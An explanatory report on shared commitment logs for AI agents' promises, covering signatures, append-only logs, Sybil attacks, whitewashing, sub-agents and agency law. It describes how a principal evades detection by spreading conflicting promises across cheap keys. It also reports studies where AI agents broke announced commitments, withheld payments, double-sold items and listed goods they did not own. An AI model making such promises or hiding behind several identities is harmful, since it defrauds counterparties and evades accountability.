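# Cheap identities, whitewashing and sub-agents as limits on logs of conflicting promises

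## How a shared log catches conflicting promises

A commitment log is a shared record to which parties add signed promises that nobody can later remove. It is meant to expose anyone who makes incompatible promises to different people. If a seller promises two buyers exclusive use of the same machine on the same night, both promises are in the log, where the buyers or anyone else can compare them. This matters for AI agents, software systems that plan and carry out dealings in open-ended environments such as online shops, because they can make promises on somebody's behalf to many parties who never meet. However, the log links two promises by the cryptographic key used to sign them, and a person or company can hold any number of keys, so the buyers may not be able to tell that both promises came from the same seller.

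### Agents, principals and names

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats an agent as a machine-learning model plus the components that give it basic functions, such as memory. An agent instance is that system running for one user, with its own history and tools. One model may therefore bargain for thousands of users at once, and a promise by one instance need not concern the users of any other. The paper proposes agent IDs, which would at minimum give each instance a unique identifier.

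AI agents are not legal entities, as Chan and colleagues note, so an agent cannot answer in court for a broken promise. Its principal is the person or organization that controls it and gains from its promises. The principal deals with others through identifiers, which are the names under which promises go out. An identifier can be a key, an account or a registry entry. A commitment is a signed promise about a stated subject, such as the use of a machine on a given night. The counterparty is the recipient of the commitment, and its exposure is what it stands to lose if nobody keeps the promise.

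Other writers define "commitment" more broadly. *Empty Commitments* (2026), for instance, includes the promises, offers and pledges that an agent makes to its own user, but not text that it drafts for the user to send to others. A commitment log covers promises that an agent makes to strangers on its principal's behalf. The signature matters so much because strangers have no shared history to rely on.

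### What a signature proves

Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US government's specification, each signatory has a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may know. To sign a promise, the signatory's software usually condenses the text into a short digest with a hash function, a calculation for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. It then computes the signature from the digest and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature. If somebody changes a word of the promise, the digest changes and the check fails, and nobody without the private key can produce a valid signature on a different text.

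The recipient can therefore show the signed promise to a third party as evidence that the holder of that key made it. Cryptographers call this property non-repudiation, and it makes two conflicting commitments damaging to the signer. A stranger can verify both signatures with one public key and read the terms, without testimony from the buyers or the seller. The signer can still claim that the key was stolen or that the promises are compatible when read properly, but can't deny that the key signed both. Making incompatible commitments to different parties, as if each were the only one, is called equivocation.

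How conclusive the evidence is depends on how the parties wrote the terms. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017), a paper on the public logs that protect websites, explains that an auditor can produce irrefutable cryptographic evidence that a log's operator has deleted an entry, but that a suspicious entry submitted by somebody else does not conclusively prove wrongdoing. This is because deletion breaks a mathematical relation, while judging a suspicious entry takes outside knowledge. If commitments have fixed fields for the machine, the date and the word "exclusive", the evidence of a conflict is nearly as conclusive as the evidence of a deletion. If they offer "priority access where possible", the buyers could still argue about whether the promises conflict.

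The signature also doesn't show who owns the key. NIST says a verifier has assurance of this only if something, such as a certificate, binds the owner's identity to the public key. Otherwise, anyone with a working key pair could sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. The standard also lets signatories generate their own key pairs. For a commitment log, the concern is a seller who signs validly with several keys of its own, rather than the impostor using someone else's name that concerns NIST.

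### What an append-only log adds

Two conflicting promises don't incriminate anyone if each recipient sees only one of them. A shared log brings the promises together. The best-developed model for such a log is Certificate Transparency, a system for monitoring certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for websites. They issue the certificates that browsers use to recognize sites, and a wrongly issued certificate can let an attacker pose as a site. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies the second version of the system, but browsers still use the first, according to Treitz (2026) in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*. Both versions use the same kind of data structure, a Merkle tree.

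The log's software builds the tree by hashing each entry, then hashing the results together in pairs until a single value, the root, remains. The operator signs the root. Because the root depends on every entry, nobody can alter or delete an old entry without changing it. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies only the neighbouring hashes on the path from that entry up to the root, and the checker recomputes the rest. In a log of seven entries, the proof for the first entry is three hashes long. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026), a design for logging what AI agents do on a user's own computer, reports proofs of 448 bytes, or fourteen 32-byte hashes, for a log of 10,000 entries. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order, and it needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes for a log of n entries.

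A dishonest operator can still show different trees to different visitors. Each visitor can check that the log has only grown since their last visit, but Treitz points out that visitors can detect the fork only if they compare what they saw. Security researchers call this trick equivocation too. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) use the word in that sense in *Agent Flight Recorder*, another logging design for agents, so readers should check whether the accused is the operator or the promiser. In both cases, the proof is two signed statements that cannot both be true. It works well against an operator because browsers keep short lists of trusted logs and everyone knows who owns each key.

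Logs can also be slow to publish entries. An operator who accepts a certificate returns a signed receipt and then has a fixed period, typically up to 24 hours, to add the certificate to the tree. The Certificate Transparency project says this gives operators time to repair faults. Laurie and colleagues calculate that a bad certificate can be used without auditors seeing it for up to twice that period. That may be tolerable for certificates that last for months, but it is far too long for a machine rented out this afternoon for tonight. A commitment log for such deals would have to publish entries much faster, or buyers would have to hold back their money until the entry appears.

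A log contains only what people put into it. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly do not aim for completeness. Their recorder protects the events that reach it but cannot guarantee that every event reaches it. In Certificate Transparency, browsers enforce logging by requiring receipts before they accept a certificate. Buyers could similarly refuse to pay on any promise that the seller has not logged.

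### Searching by name

Certificate logs rely on others to detect bad certificates. Laurie and colleagues leave that to interested parties, chiefly domain owners, and to monitors, which are services that read every new entry and can report all certificates for a given domain. Treitz counts hundreds of certificate authorities and tens of millions of new certificates a day, so hardly any owner could read every entry alone. A monitor must run continuously and keep copies of the logs, and Dahlberg and Pulls (2017), in *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs*, attribute the rise of paid or hosted monitoring services to that burden. The owner then only has to check the certificates for their own domain, and any they did not order is suspect. FreeIPA's training exercise *Using Certificate Transparency logs* has students look up their domain's certificates in crt.sh,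 a free search tool.

This works because a certificate's domain and issuer both have stable names. A domain name means the same thing to everyone, and its owner has a motive to look it up. Logs accept only certificates that lead back to an authority on an approved list, partly to keep out floods of junk, and each submission must include what a reader needs to attribute it to its issuer. A bad certificate can therefore be traced to one of a limited number of known firms. One of these was Symantec, whose rogue certificates turned up in the logs, and Treitz cites the case as a success for the system.

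A commitment log that anyone can write to has no ready index for finding conflicting promises. A promise could be about a machine, a delivery slot or a consultant's afternoon, and two descriptions of the same machine may have no words in common. The promiser may be identified only by a key generated an hour ago.

If every entry had to identify its subject by a stable name, such as a machine's serial number, a buyer could search for that number and find rival claims made under any key. The search would reveal a dispute but wouldn't prove equivocation, since three keys that claim the same serial number might belong to one cheat, or to an honest owner and two impostors. A seller could also invent a serial number if the buyer couldn't inspect the machine.

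The alternative is a stable name for the promiser, which some designs for agent records already rely on. *From Cloud-Native to Trust-Native* (2025) proposes that every agent publish a signed statement of its policies before it joins a shared task, then sign a log of its behaviour with its private key. Bindschaedler and colleagues treat two conflicting entries "from the same identity" as evidence of misbehaviour. Their scheme requires each operator to announce separately which identity is authoritative, so the name comes from outside the log.

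### Harrow Compute

Suppose Harrow Compute has exclusive use of one machine for one night. Its agents promise that night to three buyers, who each prepay $10,000. Honest dealing would bring Harrow $10,000, but the two extra promises bring in another $20,000, and at least two of the buyers get nothing for their money. Each log entry grants exclusive use of "the only machine the signer has that night". The wording matters because a seller who promised only "a machine" could claim to own three.

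Suppose first that Harrow signs everything with one key. The second buyer searches the log for that key before paying, finds the promise to the first buyer, and decides not to buy. If Harrow collects from all three buyers before the entries become visible, the log can't save their money, but each buyer can then prove the fraud to a court or to Harrow's next customer.

Suppose Harrow's agents now use three keys, one per buyer. Each buyer searches the log for the key they are dealing with and finds only one promise, with no conflict. A monitor that reads the entire log sees what look like three unrelated sellers, each with one machine rented out once. Harrow keeps the $20,000, even though every signature and proof of inclusion is valid and the log's operator has done nothing wrong.

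### The condition for detection

The difference between the two cases is easy to state formally. Write an entry as (k, s, t), where k is the key that signed it, s the subject and t the terms. Let owner(k) be the principal who controls the key k, and say that two entries clash if no single principal could honour both. For a pair of entries with keys k and k′:

- the log detects a conflict if the entries clash and k = k′;
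- a real conflict exists if the entries clash and owner(k) = owner(k′).

Leaving aside stolen and shared keys, each key has one owner, so every conflict that the log detects is real. The converse fails as soon as one owner has two keys. The log is certain to detect every real conflict only if no principal has more than one key in it. (It would also be enough if principals with several keys never put clashing promises under different ones, but nobody can check that without already knowing who owns the keys.)

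Treitz's analysis of certificate logs sets two requirements for accountability. The checks must never blame an innocent party, and when they blame nobody, the rule being checked must have held. A commitment log whose keys are easy to create can meet the first requirement but fails the second, because a lack of detected conflicts is no evidence that principals' promises are consistent.

A set of n promises that all conflict with one another contains n(n − 1)/2 conflicting pairs. If the principal spreads the promises over several keys, with nᵢ promises under key i, the log detects only the sum of nᵢ(nᵢ − 1)/2. Harrow's three promises contain three conflicts. The log detects all three if the promises share one key, one if they are split between two keys, and none if each has its own key. A principal needs n − 1 additional keys to escape detection entirely, so Harrow needs only two and stands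 to gain $20,000. Faster publication or more diligent monitors would not change the sum, because they only help people find entries that share a key.

A principal may not correspond to a single key in the log, and this causes three problems. First, a principal can use several identifiers at once, as in a Sybil attack, where one party poses as many. It then never has to make two conflicting promises under the same key, so the log doesn't reveal the conflict. Second, a principal may act through sub-agents, which another agent creates or hires to act for the same principal. Promises are then harder to attribute because the key in the log may belong to the sub-agent, and Chan and colleagues observe that common access credentials cannot link a sub-agent's activity to the agent that created it. Third, a principal can escape punishment by whitewashing, which means abandoning an exposed identifier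 and returning under a new one. For this reason, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats persistent identity as necessary for reputation mechanisms.

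## Promising under several names at once

Harrow escaped detection by signing with three keys instead of one. To catch it, the buyers would have needed to know that all three keys belonged to the same seller. Computer scientists met this problem in peer-to-peer networks, where strangers' computers store files or do calculations for one another. Such a network keeps copies of a file on several computers in case one of them fails or cheats, but this offers no protection if those computers are really one machine using different names. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur gave this trick its name and argued that large networks have no practical defence against it unless a central authority vouches for identities.

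### Douceur's argument

Douceur distinguishes entities, which are the actual participants, from identities, which are the names they present to others. An honest entity presents one identity, while a faulty one may present several. An identity can be as simple as the hash of a public key. Nobody else can forge it and its owner can use it indefinitely, but two such hashes don't show that their owners are different entities.

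The model's assumptions are deliberately favorable to the defenders. Every message reaches every honest participant within a fixed time, and nobody has enough computing power to break the cryptography. But the model excludes direct physical links between participants, because a cable to a known computer would already identify that computer.

Without a trusted agency, a participant can learn about a stranger only from its own tests or from what other participants say.

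In direct validation, a participant tests identities itself, by setting them a task that one entity could not do alone. Douceur describes three such tasks:

- **Communication.** The tester broadcasts a request and accepts only the replies that arrive within a short interval.
- **Storage.** The tester gives each identity a large amount of unique data that cannot be compressed, then asks for excerpts to check that all of them are still storing it.
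- **Computation.** The tester picks a random value y and asks for values x and z such that the hash of x, y and z together ends in n zeros. The work needed to find them is proportional to 2ⁿ⁻¹, but checking the answer takes a single hash.

The first difficulty is that the test must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to pass. A cheat with ρ times that participant's resources can then pass as at least ρ participants, rounded down. For example, someone with ten times the minimum computing power can present ten identities.

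The tests must also be simultaneous. If they come one after another, the cheat can finish the first puzzle, use the same processor for the next, and so present any number of identities. Storage tests are a partial exception, because the tester can keep asking for new excerpts of the stored data indefinitely. However, honest participants would then have to keep most of their disks full of test data.

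In indirect validation, a participant accepts any identity that q already accepted identities vouch for. If a group of cheats can get q identities accepted, those identities can vouch for an unlimited number of others. If honest participants test identities at different times, even a cheat with minimal resources can present one name to one group of q participants and another name to the next group. With |C| honest participants, the cheat can get |C|/q names, rounded down. For example, if there are 1,000 honest participants and q is 10, the cheat can have 100 names.

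Resource tests therefore work only if all participants have nearly the same resources, everyone tests everyone at the same time, and the number of participants who must vouch for an identity exceeds the number of cheats in the system. The limits on each test are mathematical results, but Douceur's claim that no large system can meet these conditions is a judgement. A dozen firms that already know one another would not need the tests.

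Douceur also points out that many systems implicitly rely on an authority. A network that identifies computers by their internet addresses depends on whoever assigns those addresses, and a change in how they are assigned can undermine the network's security.

### Two names are enough

Most Sybil attacks need many names. Protocols that let computers agree even when some of them cheat usually assume that at least two thirds of the participants are honest. In a network with 10,000 honest participants, an attacker would need more than 5,000 false names to break that assumption. A seller who makes two conflicting promises needs only two names, however many other sellers use the log.

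The seller doesn't have to present both names to the same person. If every buyer set the seller a computing puzzle before paying, Harrow could solve the first buyer's in the morning under one key and the second buyer's in the afternoon under another. To stop this, the buyers would have to test every seller in the market at once, even though they buy at different times and don't know of one another.

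This is why some otherwise successful defences against Sybil attacks don't help a commitment log. *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2008) uses a network of friendships. A cheat can create any number of names but must persuade real people to trust it, so only a few friendships connect its names to the honest part of the network. Each participant's software traces random routes of fixed length from friend to friend, and a verifier accepts a stranger if enough of the verifier's routes cross the stranger's. The routes follow fixed rules at each step, so they merge when they pass through the same friendship in the same direction. With high probability, an honest verifier accepts no more false names than the number of friendships between cheats and honest users multiplied by the length of a route.

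In an experiment with a million participants, the routes were about 2,000 steps long, so a cheat who fooled one honest person could get up to about 2,000 false names accepted. That is 0.2% of the network, far too few to outvote the honest majority. Yu and colleagues explain that such a limit is enough for most applications because they already have to tolerate some malicious users. For example, a file system that takes a majority vote among its copies still works if a few of them are bad.

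A commitment log, by contrast, can fail if a principal has even one extra name. Even if SybilGuard cut the limit from 2,000 names to two, a principal could still sign two conflicting promises with different keys. SybilGuard also doesn't identify which of the accepted names are false, so it couldn't show the buyers which keys to compare. Later methods that limit how much trust can flow to a cluster of names can reduce the buyers' losses, but they don't reveal the conflict either. Detecting it requires either that each principal have only one name or that evidence from outside the log show that two keys have the same owner.

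### What outside evidence adds

Such evidence does exist. Two keys may have paid their fees from the same account, or their promises may contain the same unusual mistake. Suppose a monitor can link any two keys of the same principal with probability q, independently for each pair. A principal who makes m conflicting promises under m keys creates m(m − 1)/2 pairs of keys. It escapes only if the monitor fails to link every one of them, so the probability of catching it is

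1 − (1 − q)^(m(m−1)/2).

With q = 0.1, the monitor catches 10% of principals who make two promises, 27% of those who make three, and 99% of those who make ten. Weak evidence therefore seems to work well against large-scale fraud, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of promises. It works badly against small-scale fraud, since the monitor would need q = 0.95 to catch two conflicting promises 95% of the time and q = 0.63 to catch Harrow's three at the same rate.

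The assumption of independence makes these figures too optimistic. Whether a monitor can link two keys depends mainly on how careful their owner is, and the same owner is behind every pair. Suppose that one principal in ten is careless and funds all its keys from one account, while the other nine keep everything separate. A randomly chosen pair of keys still has a 10% chance of being linkable. However, the monitor now catches all the careless principals and none of the careful ones, however many promises they make:

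| Conflicting promises | Pairs of keys | Caught if links are independent | Caught if one principal in ten is careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 3 | 27% | 10% |
| 5 | 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 10 | 45 | 99% | 10% |

A principal can also choose how careful to be. If monitors publish the signs they look for, the principal can avoid them, but if monitors keep the signs secret, the people they accuse can't check the evidence. Principals with the most to gain have the most reason to be careful, so they are likely to be the hardest to catch.

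The monitor may also link keys that belong to different owners. Each of Harrow's log entries is a promise of "the only machine the signer has that night". A thousand honest sellers might each promise their own machine in the same words. Any two of these promises would conflict if their keys shared an owner, and there are 499,500 pairs. If the monitor wrongly linked just one pair in 10,000, it would accuse honest sellers about 50 times. Linking keys by outside evidence therefore catches some of the cheats but gives up the log's guarantee that no innocent party is blamed.

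Sellers may also have honest reasons for using several keys, such as keeping their dealings with one customer private from another, so a link between two keys is not in itself evidence of cheating.

### Cheap names in agent registries

The best evidence on how AI agents get their names comes from ERC-8004, an open standard for registering agents on blockchains (append-only ledgers that many computers maintain together). Its developers launched it on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and review on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains up to 13 May.

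The standard's identity registry gives each agent a number and a transferable token that can point to a file describing the agent. A reputation registry lets other accounts score the agent. The standard also provides for a registry of independent checks on agents' work, but the researchers found no live version of it. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone except its owner and authorized operators can review it.

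Within three and a half months, users had registered 173,473 agents: 32,343 on Ethereum, 90,145 on BNB Smart Chain and 50,985 on Base. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description that listed at least one service.

On Ethereum, 48.3% of the agents came from 446 transactions that each registered several at once. The largest registered 182. Such batches accounted for 7.8% of the agents on Base and almost none on BNB Smart Chain. The top 1% of wallets held 58.5% of the agents on Ethereum and 54.9% on Base, but only 12.1% on BNB Smart Chain. One principal can have many wallets, so the more even spread on BNB Smart Chain is weak evidence that its agents have many different owners.

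Concentrated ownership may also be innocent. An account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 agent identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses. Another project, Olas, held 605 identities in a shared contract because each corresponded to a separate service. A monitor that treated a common origin as proof of a common owner would have linked thousands of unrelated users.

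Reviews were cheap too, with a median cost of $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. An owner can get around the ban on reviewing its own agent by funding a new wallet and submitting the review from there. To find reviewers who might be working together, Xiong and colleagues grouped wallets that had first received money from the same account. This flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. Without the flagged reviews, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base had no valid reviews left.

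A common source of money doesn't prove common control, since an exchange could be the first to fund many strangers' wallets. However, the wallets in some groups also behaved alike. On Base, one operator funded 80 reviewer wallets through a single contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 then made no further transactions. Tracing the operator linked all 3,160 pairs of wallets at once. If the operator had funded each wallet separately, there would have been no funding evidence to link any pair. The identical reviews might still have exposed the operator, but a seller who makes only two or three promises leaves much less of a pattern to find.

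Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting how much each funder or group of linked accounts can influence a score. This could work for reputation, where a few undetected fakes among many honest reviews do limited harm. But for finding two conflicting promises, it has the same weakness as SybilGuard.

Registering many names was even easier on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The cloud security company Wiz found a database that the site had left exposed and described it in *Hacking Moltbook*. The site advertised 1.5 million registered agents, but the database listed only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Moltbook did not limit how fast anyone could register agents. Nolan (2026) reports in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* that a Wiz researcher said he could register a million in minutes.

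Most of the names that *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) counts as registered were idle during its observation period, when only about 185,000 agents, or 12% of those registered, posted or commented. There may also be fewer people than owners, because an owner on Moltbook is an account on the social network X. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) classified 18,651 such accounts and found that 30.9% had no followers, which suggests that people created some of them just for Moltbook. Of the 22,020 agents in its initial observation period, 31% belonged to groups whose members shared a base name, and the largest group had 167 members.

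The registry and Moltbook figures show that one principal can have dozens or thousands of names at almost no cost, and that people already use spare names to fake reputations. The figures don't show anyone using those names to make incompatible promises. Neither system requires agents to record promises in a form that researchers could check for conflicts.

### Evidence of double promising

Most experiments on whether AI agents keep their word involve a single promise. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), nine models announced a move in simple games and then chose one privately, and they departed from their announcements in about 56.6% of scenarios. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used repeated games and found that the agents' private plans usually already contained the deviation. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026)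 tested agents that bought goods under written contracts and found that GPT-5.6-Sol defected on a cooperative supplier in 90% of games, typically by withholding the final payment. Anyone who saw the promise and what followed could detect these failures without comparing it to a second promise.

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measures double promising in a simulated second-hand market, where AI agents list goods, negotiate and arrange deliveries for invented users. The platform doesn't reserve an item when a seller accepts an offer, so a seller with one tablet can accept offers from two buyers. The simulator keeps a separate record of every item, and the researchers count a failure when a seller commits one item to several buyers.

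They ran three markets of 100 agents for 30 simulated days. They then copied each market, put one of five models in control of 20 agents in each copy, and ran the copies for another seven days. The ordinary instructions told agents to list only items they owned and to describe them truthfully. Even so, all five models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. They made 71 such attempts in total, ranging from 7 by GPT-5.4 to 28 by GPT-5.4-mini.

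When the researchers added sales targets and deadlines, total attempts rose by 51% to 107, with an increase for every model. Part of this may reflect more trading, since deals involving the tested agents rose by 32%. Instructions to exploit other traders, which mentioned listing goods the agent did not own and overstating their condition, produced 116 attempts.

These results suggest that agents can make conflicting promises without being told to cheat, perhaps because they lose track of what they have already sold. A seller that merely loses track has no reason to use several keys, so a log indexed by key would catch it. The simulation doesn't test sellers that deliberately split their promises between names, because each agent trades under one name throughout. None of these experiments shows how often principals would split promises this way if a log made it worthwhile.

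In the simulation, the researchers can find a conflict by looking up the item, so they would find it even if the seller had used a different name for each buyer.

### Indexing by the thing promised

This suggests that a log may not need one identifier per principal. If the log compared entries by the subject of the promise instead of by key, the seller would gain nothing by splitting promises between keys.

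Since serial numbers are easy to invent or copy, the method needs a register that gives each thing exactly one name and shows who is entitled to make promises about it. Buyers must also consult the register, or refuse promises that it doesn't contain.

Digital coins meet these conditions. The ledger of a cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin identifies each sum available to spend and accepts only one payment from it. If someone tries to pay two people with the same sum, the ledger rejects one of the payments, and nobody has to know who the payer is. The agent tokens in ERC-8004 work similarly. Each has a number and one current owner, so the registry can't record it as belonging to two buyers at once.

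Official registers do the same for some physical assets. A land register gives each parcel a number and records its owner, and a buyer can search by that number before paying. If the same parcel is claimed under three keys, the buyer can see which of them, if any, the recorded owner has authorized, which a serial number alone would not show. A delay between the sale and its registration still leaves time for a second sale, as slow publication does in a commitment log.

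Harrow's machine could have a name of this kind. Douceur mentions a platform that binds machines to cryptographic keys embedded in their hardware. If the log required the machine's own signature on every promise about it, Harrow's three promises for the same night would appear together, whichever of its own keys Harrow used. The buyers would also have some assurance that the machine existed.

This still requires a central authority to guarantee that each machine has only one name, and Douceur points out that hardware keys rely on the company behind them. If Harrow could register the machine under two names, it could carry out a Sybil attack with fake machines instead of fake sellers. Machine names may still be easier to police than seller names, because a few manufacturers can issue them and each new name should require a new machine.

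But many promises, such as promises of capacity, are not about a thing that anyone could register. A cloud company may promise 100 hours of computing to each of 50 customers without saying which machines will do the work. No two of these promises conflict, but the company can't honour them all if the total exceeds its capacity, which the log doesn't record. *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments* (2026) describes the same problem in simulated worlds, where requests for an object with limited capacity can each be valid but jointly impossible to satisfy. An auditor would need to know the company's capacity and add up everything it had promised, and the company could keep the total for each key low by spreading its promises across several keys.

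Conflicting promises of effort are even harder to detect. If a consultant's agent promises each of three clients that their project will be her "top priority", there is no register of priorities to search. A register of her working hours might serve as a substitute, but it would have to record whose hours they are, which brings back the problem of identifying the promiser.

The same is true of exclusivity. Suppose a company promises a retailer that it will supply nobody else in the region. The promise is about the company's own conduct, so its subject has a stable name only if the company does. If the company supplies a rival under another name, an index of products won't help unless it shows that both names belong to the same company. Harrow's wording, "the only machine the signer has", has the same weakness, since its meaning depends on who the signer is.

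Even a physical object may have several descriptions. Harrow could offer the same machine to one buyer as "server 7 in the Oslo data centre" and to another as "an eight-processor machine in northern Europe", and software that compares names would find no match. A buyer can insist on the registered name, but then can't accept an equivalent machine, which may be cheaper and is often all the buyer needs.

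Dishonest sellers might also switch to selling imaginary goods. In the simulation by Wang and colleagues, average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33 per tested agent when agents were instructed to exploit other traders, and most of the increase came from goods the sellers had never held. One agent listed a vacuum cleaner it did not own and accepted an offer of $150. A register of real items would have no record of that vacuum cleaner, let alone a second promise about it. The register would protect buyers only if they refused to buy anything that wasn't in it.

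### Conflicts that nobody notices

The missing index matters less when the conflict would become apparent anyway. Harrow's three buyers all expect to use the machine on the same night, and at least two of them will find that they can't. Those buyers will know that the promises made to them were broken, even if they never learn why. If Harrow used one key, the log could show them that the cause was a double sale rather than a breakdown. If Harrow used three, each disappointed buyer sees only one failure by one seller, which Harrow can blame on a fault in the machine.

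Non-delivery reveals a conflict only if somebody checks the delivery. Wang and colleagues examined the deals their platform recorded as complete, assuming that a buyer who inspected the goods would notice a missing item and refuse the deal. Under ordinary instructions, the platform still recorded four deals for unavailable items as complete because the buyers had confirmed them without inspecting anything. AI agents that confirm purchases automatically could make such cases more common.

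Overselling capacity may go unnoticed for longer. Suppose a company can serve eight customers at once but has promised guaranteed access to ten, each of whom turns up on a given night with probability 0.7, independently of the others. More than eight will turn up on only about 15% of nights. On the other nights everyone who turns up is served, and the company has collected two extra fees. Airlines sell seats on the same principle, but a passenger who knows the airline overbooks has not been guaranteed a seat in the way these ten customers were guaranteed access.

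Some conflicting promises never cause a failure to deliver. A data broker's agent might sell the same "exclusive" dataset to three investment funds. Each fund receives a complete, working copy, but not the advantage over competitors that it paid for. The funds may notice that their trades have become less profitable, but that could have many other causes. Matching fingerprints of the file in all three log entries would expose the broker, unless it changed a few rows before each sale to give each copy a different fingerprint.

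Buyers need a log most in cases like this, because nothing else is likely to reveal the conflict. The promise in these cases is also often about the promiser's own conduct, where an index of things helps least. A buyer can ask for a clause that covers every name the seller uses. This would strengthen a claim in court if the other sales came to light, but it would not help the buyer find those sales in the log.

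## Sub-agents and the question of whose promise it is

A seller can also end up with many names without trying to hide anything. If Harrow uses a dozen sub-agents to find customers for its machine, each may sign with its own key, and two of them may unknowingly sell the same night to different buyers. Companies already give software far more identities than they give people. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an analysis of 27 million software identities, belonging to ordinary programs as well as AI agents, that found 144 of them for every human one.

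To tell whether two promises conflict, a log therefore needs a rule for when promises by different agents count as one party's.

### Choosing the unit

The rule could group promises by signing key, running instance, underlying model, deployer (the company that runs the agent), the legal entity that the promise commits, or that entity's corporate group. Any of these choices can hide a conflict by treating one party's promises as unrelated, or lead to false accusations against honest sellers by treating different parties' promises as one party's.

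The cases below involve two more companies. Calder, a rival of Harrow, also rents out a single machine, and Fenn is a broker whose agents sell computing time on behalf of other firms.

| Case | Do the promises count as one party's? | Units that give the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two Harrow sub-agents sell the same night | Yes | Key, instance; model, if the two differ |
| Two customers' agents use the same model | No | Model; deployer, if one company hosts both |
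| One Fenn agent sells for both Harrow and Calder | No | Key, instance, model, deployer |
| Harrow and a Fenn agent both sell Harrow's night | Yes | Key, instance, deployer; model, if the two differ |
| Two Harrow subsidiaries sell the same night on a shared machine | Yes, from the buyers' point of view | Key, instance, legal entity; model, if the two differ |
| Harrow sells an agent's identity and the new owner uses it | No | Key; instance and model, if the agent comes with the name |

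A key is too narrow a unit for a company with many agents and too broad for a broker. If a Fenn agent uses one key to promise Harrow's only machine to one buyer and Calder's only machine to another, both promises can be kept, but a log indexed by key would show a conflict. Instances have the same faults and are harder to tell apart. Otsuka and colleagues point out that anyone with access can copy a container image, a model file or an access key indefinitely, and that no cryptographic test distinguishes the copies.

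A shared model is hardly any evidence that two sellers are related. Knowing an agent's model is more useful for detecting tampering. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes identifying an agent by its behaviour, its cryptographic key, a fingerprint of its model and a record of who delegated authority to it. The fingerprint and the behaviour are meant to reveal whether somebody has swapped the model, but only the delegation record shows who is responsible for the agent.

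Counting by deployer works if Harrow runs its own agents. If Harrow rents them from a hosting service, all the service's customers have the same deployer. If Harrow hires Fenn, the deployers differ even though both promises commit Harrow.

Counting promises by the legal entity they commit works in every case except the subsidiaries'. Each subsidiary made only one promise, but the buyers suffer the same double sale. Counting by corporate group would catch it, but would also wrongly flag two subsidiaries that had each sold a machine of their own. How far to look behind a company to its owners is a separate problem that arises whether or not the company uses agents.

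Conflicts are therefore best judged by the principal behind each promise, who may not own the key that signed it. Let p(e) be the principal for whom the signer made entry e. Two clashing entries e and e′ are a real conflict if p(e) = p(e′). The earlier condition used owner(k), which assumed that each key served one principal, so that any clash under a single key was real. Once brokers use the log, comparing keys can falsely implicate innocent sellers as well as miss guilty ones.

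Each entry would then need a field for the principal. If Fenn could fill it in freely, any stranger could make promises in Harrow's name. The buyer needs to know when a promise legally binds Harrow, and needs a technical way to check that this one does.

### When a promise binds the principal

In common-law countries such as England and the United States, agency law determines when one person's promise binds another. An "agent" here is a person or company that acts for somebody else.

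An agent has actual authority to make a promise if the principal has told it to make promises of that kind, or has behaved in a way that reasonably leads the agent to think it may. If Harrow instructs Fenn to sell Friday night, Fenn's promise commits Harrow even if nobody at Harrow has heard of the buyer. Principals ordinarily hire agents to get deals without negotiating them, and in return they must honour promises they didn't know about.

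Apparent authority depends on what the principal has led outsiders to believe. Suppose Harrow's website sends buyers to Fenn, but Harrow has privately told Fenn not to sell weekends. A buyer who reasonably relies on the website can usually hold Harrow to a weekend sale. An agent can't create apparent authority by its own claims, so a key doesn't commit Harrow just because its holder claims to act for Harrow. It might if Harrow's website lists the key as approved. If Harrow dismisses an agent but leaves its key on the list, Harrow may still have to honour the agent's later promises.

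An agent may also sell in its own name without saying that it acts for someone else. If Fenn does this with Harrow's actual authority, Harrow is an undisclosed principal, and a buyer who later finds out can normally pursue either company. If Harrow sold the same night once directly and once through Fenn, both promises would legally be Harrow's, but the log would show two unrelated sellers.

Undisclosed agency is legal and has honest uses. A developer that needs ten adjoining plots may buy them through agents so that the last owner doesn't triple the price. A log that required every entry to name its principal in public would rule this out. Chan and colleagues describe a compromise in which a trusted intermediary could hold the identity linked to an agent and release it when somebody needed it for legal action, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. That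 would help a buyer who already suspected a double sale, but the intermediary would have to compare the hidden principals itself to find one that nobody suspected.

Whose promise it is also depends on the contract between the two companies. If Fenn buys the night from Harrow and resells it, Fenn is its own principal and its promise isn't Harrow's, though the log entry could be the same as if Fenn had sold the night as Harrow's agent.

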